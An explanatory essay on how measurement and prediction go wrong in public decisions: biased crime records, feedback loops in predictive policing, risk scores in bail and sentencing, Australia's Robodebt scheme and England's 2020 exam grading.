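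An official who judged the audit by the reported figures would be wrong in both cases. If crime stayed the same, five fewer districts would report a quiet year, and the city would seem more dangerous than before. If crime fell, the reports would show 16 more quiet districts when there were only 14 more. Gibilisco and Horz also find in their model that a policy's effect on reported crime differs from its effect on true crime, and that the reported figures can overstate or understate the true effect.

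Philadelphia is an extreme case. Seidman and Couzens report that the city's count of major crimes rose by 70 per cent, from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953. The count rose because a new police commissioner had discovered that officers were faking the records and had introduced a central reporting system.

Random recording mistakes tend to cancel out, so they do less harm than policies that change how officers record crime, such as threatening to replace commanders whose figures do not fall. These changes in recording can also distort evaluations of later policies. If Washington's police were understating crime before the federal takeover and recorded it more fully afterwards, comparing the two periods would make the takeover look less effective than it was.

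### Patrols that produce their own data

Even if every officer records crimes honestly, police find some kinds of crime only where they look for them. People who buy and sell drugs seldom report each other, so the number of recorded drug offences depends partly on where officers patrol. Some police forces have used such records to decide where to patrol next.

*Predictive policing* is the use of data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The best-known product, PredPol, adapted a model of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate for its area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect then fades. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that PredPol predicts where incidents will be recorded, because records are its only information about crime.

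In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. They gave the software police records and used public health data to estimate where people who used drugs lived. Ensign and colleagues report that the software repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and that its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) says these neighbourhoods were predominantly Black.

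Suppose a city has 100 officers and two districts, North and South. North has 60 per cent of the crime, so an officer posted there finds 3 crimes a month, while one posted in South finds 2. The chief first splits the officers evenly, then each month divides them in proportion to the crimes found in each district the month before.

| Month | Officers in North | Officers in South | Crimes found in North | Crimes found in South |
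|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 180 | 80 |
| 3 | 69 | 31 | 208 | 62 |
| 4 | 77 | 23 | 231 | 46 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 251 | 33 |
| 6 | 88 | 12 | 265 | 23 |

After the first month, the chief has the correct split between North and South, 60 to 40. But North then has more officers as well as more crime, so its share of the records rises to 69 per cent. By month 6, South has 40 per cent of the crime and 12 per cent of the officers. Nobody has falsified any records, and crime has not changed in either district.

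Ensign and colleagues prove a general result using an urn of coloured balls. Red balls represent recorded crimes in one district and black balls those in the other. Each day, a ball drawn at random determines which district a single officer visits, and the ball is then returned to the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. When one district has even slightly more crime, say 11 per cent against 10, the officer eventually goes there almost every time. When the districts have equal crime, the final split depends on luck and the starting mix of balls. A district that starts with more recorded crime will therefore tend to keep getting more patrols, and the records will never show that the two districts have equal crime.

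This proof is about the long run, which may be very long. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the chief in the example would need about two years to move from an even split to 90 per cent of officers in one district, and crime might well change in that time. The result also depends on what the police are trying to do. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 60 per cent of the crime should get 60 per cent of the officers. A chief who wanted only to find as many crimes as possible would deliberately send everyone to North, where each officer finds more.

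### Correcting for where officers went

In every month of the example, officers in North find 3 crimes each and officers in South find 2. The chief could therefore have avoided the error by comparing crimes per officer instead of total crimes.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same idea. A force that sends 90 per cent of its patrols to one district and 10 per cent to the other would discard 90 per cent of the crimes officers discover in the first, and 10 per cent of those they discover in the second, before giving the records to the software. In month 6 of the example, the chief would keep about 12 per cent of the 265 crimes in North and 88 per cent of the 23 in South. That leaves roughly 31 and 21, a split of 60 to 40 again. A police force can do this without access to the inner workings of a commercial product, because the correction changes only the input data.

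The researchers tested the correction on two Oakland districts, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use. The right share of officers for the first district was 56.7 per cent. The uncorrected urn model ended up sending all of them there, while the corrected one settled near the right share. PredPol's predictions varied wildly from one run to the next without the correction. With it, they were still noisy but stayed around the right value.

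Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those records do not depend on where officers are. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60 per cent of the officers, fairly close to the correct 56.7. This suggests that the danger is much greater for drug offences than for burglaries, which victims often report. But the calculation assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they do not. In their simulations, PredPol still seemed vulnerable to the loop with many reports.

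The correction has a similar limit. It removes the effect of sending more officers to a district, but not the label bias that enters arrest records when officers find a larger share of the crimes there. If North and South had equal drug use, but people bought drugs on the street in North and at home in South, officers might still find 3 crimes in North for every 2 in South. The corrected system would then settle on a 60 to 40 split when the right split was 50 to 50.

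### Predictive policing in use

The Oakland results come from simulations, so they do not show that a loop has occurred in a working police force. The Seattle research, which linked arrest rates to where police were concentrated, is field evidence for one part of such a loop. To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would also have to show that those arrests changed later forecasts and that the forecasts changed where officers went.

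Several things could weaken a loop outside a simulation. Officers spend part of their time answering calls and may ignore the forecast. Visible patrols may also deter crime, so recorded crime in a heavily patrolled district would fall and the software would send fewer officers there. Other influences could strengthen the loop. Seidman and Couzens describe a loop that involves no software, in which a rise in recorded crime attracts press coverage, worried residents report more incidents, and recorded crime rises again.

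Predictive policing spread in the United States after 2009, when the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models. Some tools forecast where crime will occur, and others forecast who will be involved. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 assessment by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, judged these tools promising but their results mixed. It contrasted them with hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers in the few places where most crime occurs and is supported by some of the strongest evidence in criminology. It recommended that police agencies confirm that a predictive tool works and combine it with safeguards.

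Hot-spot policing can also create a feedback loop. A sergeant who sends patrols wherever last month's map shows the most drug arrests follows the same rule as the chief in the example, but without software. In either case, a force that wants to correct the figures has to record where its officers went as well as what they found.

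## Risk scores in court: predicted gains and observed effects

The risk scores that many American judges read before releasing or sentencing someone also rely partly on arrest records, so they carry label bias from whom the police arrest. The scores may still improve on judges' earlier decisions, because a judge without a score has to guess the same risk from the same file, and people are often poor at such guesses.

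### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. An expert can weigh the facts mentally, or a clerk can put them into a fixed formula. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did roughly as well as the expert or better. William Grove and colleagues later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent.

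Unlike experts, a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. But experts sometimes know relevant facts that no formula includes. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore that prediction. Experts who can overrule a formula do better than the formula only if they can tell which additional facts justify overruling it.

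Judges often seem to predict reoffending poorly and decide cases inconsistently. Ludwig and Mullainathan review the evidence in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). In the 1970s, Gottfredson asked judges in a New Jersey county to record how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the defendants' actual reoffending, measured 20 years later. Eren and Mocan found that Louisiana judges passed sentences about 6 per cent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

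Judges may also consider fewer things than they believe, so the judgement that a risk score replaces may already be a simple one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite an experiment on bail by Dhami and Ayton, in which a rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants. Dhami found the same pattern in the records of two British courts.

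### The New York bail study

The best-known estimate of what courts could gain from a formula comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on part of the data to predict from the charge, criminal record and age whether a released defendant would miss a court date, then tested it on other cases. New York suited the study because its law required bail judges to consider only risk, chiefly whether the defendant would return to court.

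The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem with small loans. When a model would refuse a loan that an officer granted, a researcher can look up whether the borrower repaid, but when the model would grant a loan that the officer refused, no repayment record exists.

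Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using differences between judges, to whom courts assigned cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 160 |
| Lenient judge's cases, after jailing the 100 with the highest predicted risk | 800 | 130 |

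The strict judge jails 100 more people than the lenient one but chooses them no better than chance, so missed court dates fall only in proportion to the number of people released. The model chooses 100 people from those the lenient judge released, and 50 of them missed a date. The researcher does not have to guess any outcomes in the last row, because the lenient judge released all 100 and the court recorded whether they missed a date.

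Real judges in New York behaved rather like the strict judge in the table. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that the additional people stricter judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious.

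To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Many defendants jailed by strict judges closely resembled defendants released by lenient ones. Others had no such counterparts, because even the most lenient judges jailed people like them. For these, the researchers repeated the simulation under different assumptions about how much riskier the defendants were than they appeared from their files.

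In one simulation, the model reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, but Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

### Considerations missing from the prediction

A simulated gain of this kind is real only if judges were trying to improve the outcome the model predicts. A judge may release a mother despite a high risk that she will miss a hearing, because nobody else can look after her children. The simulation would count that release as a mistake. The children's welfare is an *omitted payoff*, a consideration that matters to the judge but is not part of the outcome the model predicts.

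Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether several other goals judges might have, called omitted payoffs, could explain the model's gains. The model's choices also reduced violent crime, which judges might care about more than missed hearings. The model could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities, which judges might want to avoid. The gains also remained after checks for the possibility that judges were favouring defendants with jobs or spouses.

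The researchers then trained another model to predict what judges would decide, instead of what defendants would do. Following this model's predictions reduced crime more than the judges' own decisions did. The model reproduced the judges' consistent practices without their departures in particular cases. If those departures had mostly reflected useful knowledge about risk, dropping them would have made the results worse. So judges apparently made exceptions much more often than the cases warranted.

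These tests cover only considerations that someone recorded. No court file measures how much harm three months in jail would do to a particular family, and a count of crimes and jail places leaves out the harm a judge prevents by departing from habit. In a later analysis of the same data, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan made weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether it would help to replace all their decisions depended on how one valued the different outcomes.

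Courts have hardly used models as complex as the New York one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one example, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most courts that use scores rely on simpler tools, which add up points for a few facts such as age and past convictions. Researchers often rate these tools by the probability that a randomly chosen person with the label, such as a new arrest, scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. In a review of six pretrial tools, this probability ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the tools rank people better than chance but make many mistakes.

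### Kentucky and Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) pointed out that a risk score's effect on outcomes depends crucially on how judges use it. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Release without payment became the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could overrule that default.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that judges then changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Judges overruled the default about two-thirds of the time and gradually returned to their old habits over the following years. Released defendants missed more court dates and committed more crimes. Pruss, in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, cites research from Kentucky in which judges were more likely to overrule a low score and impose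 harsher conditions when the defendant was Black.

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly so that judges would send fewer low-risk people to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded by giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But the researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment, and the effect of the scores faded over time.

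One reason is that youth raises a defendant's score, because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long regarded it as a reason for a lighter sentence. They think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Virginia's judges continued to show leniency to young defendants despite their higher scores.

This leniency seems to have served a legitimate goal other than preventing reoffending, since sentences are also meant to reflect culpability. A researcher who assumed that the judges cared only about reoffending would have recorded it as bad prediction. The New York bail results therefore do not carry over easily to sentencing, where judges have more purposes to serve. But the same discretion also let judges in Virginia depart from the recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants, which no purpose of sentencing supports.

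Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, with slightly more reoffending. This would have achieved the legislature's main aim of reducing imprisonment. However, they assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. The New York researchers worked hard to avoid that assumption, because judges may have imprisoned people for good reasons that the score did not reflect.

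### The Dane County trial

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules statewide, so other changes at the time could have affected the results. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. The foundation Arnold Ventures funded the development of this widely known score.

The PSA uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. It gives one number from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A separate set of rules, based partly on local policy, turns these into a recommendation for either a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, or cash bail, which the defendant has to deposit before leaving jail.

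The commissioner (the judicial officer in charge) received the score and the recommendation in a random half of the hearings. In the other half, the commissioner received neither, but the researchers still knew what the recommendation would have been. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 early cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner without the score | Commissioner with the score |
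|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70 per cent of cases when the commissioner had not seen it, and in 75.5 per cent when the commissioner had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway. The share of defendants who received cash bail barely changed, from 25.2 to 25.6 per cent, so the score had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did. It could matter in hearings like one reported by PBS Wisconsin, where the prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The commissioner thought it was "a close call" and followed the PSA, ordering a signature bond.

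The final results come from *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the commissioner had the score and 58 per cent when the commissioner did not. But the share of cases with a new crime was 28 per cent with the score and 27 per cent without it, a gap that chance could easily explain. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

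Danser and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA may have been poor at telling defendants apart in Dane County, where people with high and low scores for missing court missed it at fairly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants. If the score changed the decision in 6 per cent of cases, and these were no more likely than others to involve someone whom bail could influence, it would have affected the behaviour of about 3 defendants in every 1,000. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped much. Wang and colleagues' warning that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision applies here.

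Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the recommendation had decided every case. They counted it as an error to demand cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or to give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved. The recommendation alone would have produced more needless demands for cash than the commissioner did. Whether it was worse overall depends on how much each error matters. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the commissioner if a needless demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it favoured the commissioner even if a needless demand was only 0.35 times as bad as the crime. The researchers tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found no clear evidence at any of them that the recommendation alone was better.

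They ran the same test with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and it was also harsher than the commissioner. Much stronger models exist now, but a newer one given the same dozen facts would still lack the information the commissioner heard at the hearing.

The New York study made a different comparison, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this one. Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model and the judges at the same rate of jailing, so only the choice of whom to jail differed. In Dane County, the system recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the commissioner imposed it in about 25 per cent. A system that requires cash more often will usually require it unnecessarily from more people. The rules that turned scores into recommendations may be partly at fault, and a more lenient cut-off might have done better.

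Before the final results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020. The Harvard team is running trials of the PSA in other places and plans to combine the results. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still described the Dane County experiment as the first randomised field trial of a risk score's effect on judges.

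### When judges overrule the score

Other field evidence is more favourable but weaker. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes a study of more than 60,000 cases by the research organisation MDRC. After the North Carolina county adopted the PSA in 2014, courts used money bail less and released more people, and neither missed court dates nor new crime increased. The county had also changed other policies and trained its judges, so the PSA may account for only part of these results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a review by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies and found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

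Judges often overrule the recommendations of risk assessment tools. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances from 2021 to 2023. New York City's current tool estimates whether a defendant will return to court, and it recommended unconditional release in 88 per cent of cases. For felonies the figure was nearly 80 per cent, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). Judges followed these recommendations about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

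A judge who refuses to release an accused attacker may be worried about danger, which the tool does not measure, or may simply be reacting to the charge, as judges in the earlier New York data seem to have done. The rate of disagreement is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether the judges or the tool made better decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues that compared the results of 62 judges with those the score would have produced at each judge's rate of release. Some judges did better than the algorithm. They were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. Judges who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, although this is a poor predictor of misbehaviour. These differences suggest that the freedom to overrule a score helps when a judge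 notices something relevant, but that many judges notice the wrong things. With only 62 judges, this explanation is tentative, but it fits Meehl's point about broken legs.

Ludwig and Mullainathan blame most of the disappointing results on how people build and introduce the tools. They say developers forget that judges have other goals, know things the data omit, and will respond to the score in their own way. They also think a badly built algorithm is easier to fix than human psychology. The New York simulation supports their optimism about what a better prediction could do. But a better algorithm would not solve the problems in Virginia, where judges had a workable score and partly rejected its purpose, or in Dane County, where the decision itself seems to have had little effect on behaviour.

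### How a score can change the question

Even a judge who makes the final decision may decide differently because a score puts one consideration on the page as a number and leaves the rest in prose. Suppose that someone deciding on release treats a new crime as 100 units of harm and detention as 20. That person will jail a defendant if

100 × (probability of a new crime) > 20

which means above a risk of 20 per cent. The purpose of a score is to improve the estimate of the probability. But if seeing a number leads the person to treat a crime as 125 units of harm, the cut-off falls to 16 per cent. A defendant whose risk is 18 per cent then goes to jail instead of home, although the estimate of the risk has not changed and nobody has decided that courts should be stricter.

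For *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants or granting government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk. The researchers separately measured how the estimate affected people's perception of risk and how it affected their decisions at a given level of perceived risk.

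In the bail cases, participants who saw the risk estimate reacted more sharply as perceived risk rose, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, they became more cautious about default at any given level of risk. This reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 per cent, although the programme was meant to help people who needed money. Both shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

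The participants were not judges and their predictions affected nobody's liberty, so the effects may differ in size in court. Other laboratory studies suggest that people do not always follow a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases. In an earlier study, Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw a score predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the score alone.

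The Dane County results partly resemble those of Green and Chen's bail experiment. When commissioners saw the score, they required cash bail from more of the defendants who scored 5, although the total share of defendants with cash bail hardly changed. The commissioners may have given risk more weight, or they may only have learned which defendants were risky. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded how risky the commissioners thought each defendant was.

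### Prediction and punishment

Pruss extends the argument to sentencing. She argues that even an unbiased score would change how people think about punishment, an effect she calls *domain distortion*. Most critics instead ask whether a score is biased, which suggests that an unbiased one would be acceptable.

A risk tool gives the same output whenever it receives the same facts, so Pruss argues that anyone who uses one to make sentences consistent and limit judges' discretion is assuming that legal formalism is right. Formalists hold that the law has a fixed meaning and that a judge who applies it properly reaches the one correct result. Legal realists, their opponents, hold that judges must interpret the law in light of its purpose and of a changing society.

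Courts normally decide guilt and punishment separately. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a predicted offence lets a possible future finding of guilt affect the punishment for a past one. Tools such as COMPAS, a commercial product that many American courts use, also include facts about education, family and income, which have little bearing on how much blame a person deserves. Relying on these facts makes sense if the sentence is meant to prevent crime, so a court that adopts the tool takes a side, without debate, in an old dispute about what punishment is for.

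Pruss's argument about the purpose of punishment is the more convincing of the two. A forecast of rearrest is not a statement of what the law requires, and a judge who is free to ignore it has not become a formalist. Pruss accepts that the effect depends on how much the score influences the judge, and that judges were allowed to consider the risk of reoffending long before anyone calculated it. In Virginia, judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency, so the score did not replace their own view of blame. When judges do follow a score, however, the sentence will reflect facts that a court concerned only with blame would have to ignore.

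In *Punishing Risk* (2018), the law professor Erin Collins argued that many risk tools used in sentencing were designed to help prison and probation services decide which offenders to supervise closely and what treatment to offer them, not to help judges set sentences. Unemployment is useful information for a probation officer, who can help someone find work. But a judge may respond to a high score that partly reflects unemployment by lengthening the sentence. Collins compared using the tools in sentencing to prescribing a drug for a condition it was never approved to treat.

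Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, defended risk tools in *Just Algorithms* (2021). He would set the minimum and maximum sentence by what the offender deserves, and use risk only to choose between them. If a burglary deserves one to three years, a high score could justify holding the burglar for the third year but never a fourth, and a low score would be a reason for release after one. Slobogin expects this to reduce imprisonment, because many prisoners are at low risk, and judges and parole boards without a score tend to keep people in to be safe. Courts would also have to state openly that the extra time is for prevention, which answers much of Pruss's complaint about a hidden choice of purpose, but not the objection that two equally guilty burglars should never serve different terms because one is younger or poorer.

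In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson replied to a different criticism, that the tools are racially biased. She argued that the fault lies in prediction itself, because anyone who predicts the future from the past, whether by formula or intuition, will carry past inequality forward. The dispute over COMPAS, which Pruss also describes, illustrates this. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that the tool was more likely to give high scores to Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend than to white defendants who did not. The manufacturer answered that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates.

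Both statements can be true. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of 100 people into a high band and a low band. In each group, 60 per cent of people in the high band are later rearrested, compared with 20 per cent in the low band.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high band | 50 | 20 |
| People in the low band | 50 | 80 |
| People not rearrested | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, people in the high band | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

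A score has the same meaning in both groups, yet among people who stayed out of trouble, those in group A were three times as likely to have a high score. A judge who sorted the same people equally well by intuition would make the same pattern of errors. Mayson's argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who would abolish the tools but let judges go on predicting. It is a weaker defence of using the tools, because a court can also give prediction less influence. She suggested that courts might respond to high risk more often with support, such as help with housing or treatment, than with detention.

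### State v. Loomis

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court issued the leading American decision on risk scores in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a car that the police linked to a shooting. The judge referred to his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk, when sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this denied him due process because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he could not challenge it.

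The court rejected his appeal. Pruss explains that the court reasoned that the score was additional information and not the sole basis for the sentence. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can live safely under supervision, and what conditions to impose. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores must carry warnings for the judge, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about racial bias. The court also noted, as Collins does, that COMPAS was intended for the corrections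 department, not the sentencing court.

Permitted and forbidden uses of the score are hard to separate. A judge who concludes from a high score that an offender cannot live safely under supervision has in effect found a reason for prison. The court relied on judges to use the score only as permitted and to show in their reasons that they had done so. Pruss describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn that casts doubt on this safeguard. They gave federal judges fictitious cases that varied in the strength of the legal precedent and the defendant's personal character. The defendant's legally irrelevant character predicted the decisions better than the precedent did, but the judges mentioned only the law in their written reasons.

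## When a measured rule decides without a person

A judge who receives a risk score can still set it aside, as many in Kentucky did. But in some welfare and education systems, a computer applies the rule and sends out the result without an official reading the file first.

An official who applies a crude rule can notice when a case does not fit it. A payslip in the file may contradict the figure on the form, or the person at the counter may explain something the form does not ask about. A computer that has only the figure on the form will apply the rule anyway and make the same mistake in every similar case.

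Officials who can overrule a rule correct some of its errors, but they also overrule some of its correct answers. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 10,000 of 100,000 cases. If officials correct half of these errors and wrongly overrule 3 per cent of the 90,000 correct answers, the total falls to 7,700 errors. If they wrongly overrule 8 per cent, it rises to 12,200, more than the rule would make alone.

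### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, widely known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients had reported to the Department of Human Services. The tax office had separate figures from employers for each person's annual income.

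Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the official inquiry's account of what happened next. The system compared the two sets of figures and told recipients to explain any discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, or accepted the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. It raised a debt wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received.

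Suppose a woman picks fruit for half the year. She earns A$1,600 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. For the other 13 she has no work, correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, she can earn A$100 a fortnight before her benefit falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar. Her employer's return gives the whole year as her period of employment.

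| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight of work | A$1,600 | A$800 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$800 |
| Benefit due in each of those fortnights | A$500 | A$150 |
| Overpayment in each of those fortnights | A$0 | A$350 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$4,550 |

The department would demand A$5,005, including the 10 per cent penalty the scheme could add, from a woman who owed nothing. Using the correct dates of employment would have prevented this error, but dates do not help when pay varies from week to week. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* cites official data from 2014 showing that about 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods. It also quotes a former student who worked full-time for six months and then claimed a study allowance. The department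 averaged the wages over the whole year.

Before 2015, officials used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the result matched their real income. Compliance officers examined the file, talked to the recipient and asked employers for information. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each past year. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and its predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of the process as far as possible. Recipients now had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

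According to a whistleblower in early 2017, even the remaining staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided. A pilot had indicated that about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. Senior managers still judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the amount saved.

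According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It admitted during the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging. The judge, Bernard Murphy, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". At that point he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

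The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme's averaging did not give accurate results or comply with the Social Security Act. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, including from the ombudsman who investigated it in 2017. Holmes described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. None of those deaths led the department to review the whole system.

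The scheme also lost money. The government had expected it to save A$1.7 billion, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The Commission put the total cost at A$971 million and the savings at about A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million, according to figures read out by the minister Bill Shorten (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

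Robodebt began with an error. The law already set a formula based on income in each fortnight, so there was no complex judgement to replace, but the department applied it to an income figure that didn't show when the person had earned the money. Loss by optimisation helps explain why the error lasted more than four years. A false debt added as much to the reported savings as a real one, and nobody in charge was counting false debts.

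### Exam grades without exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. According to the *Executive summary* (2020) by Ofqual, the exams regulator, pupils would instead receive the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. The education secretary told Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. In 2019 about a quarter of grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, were A or A*. If teachers' own grades had stood in 2020, the share would have been closer to two-fifths, and universities and employers could not have compared that year's pupils with those of other years.

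For an A-level class of more than about 15 pupils, the procedure was roughly this:

1. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and ranked the pupils in each subject from best to worst.
2. The exam board worked out what share of the school's pupils had achieved each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
3. The board adjusted those shares if the new class had done better or worse than earlier classes in the exams that pupils take at 16.
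4. The board gave out the resulting grades in rank order, ignoring the grades the teachers had proposed.
5. Small changes to the grade boundaries then brought the national totals into line.

Ofqual's *Standardising grades in summer 2020* (2020) explained the use of past results to schools. Where the board had earlier results for every pupil, the third step amounts to:

share of a grade = past share + (share predicted for this class − share predicted for earlier classes)

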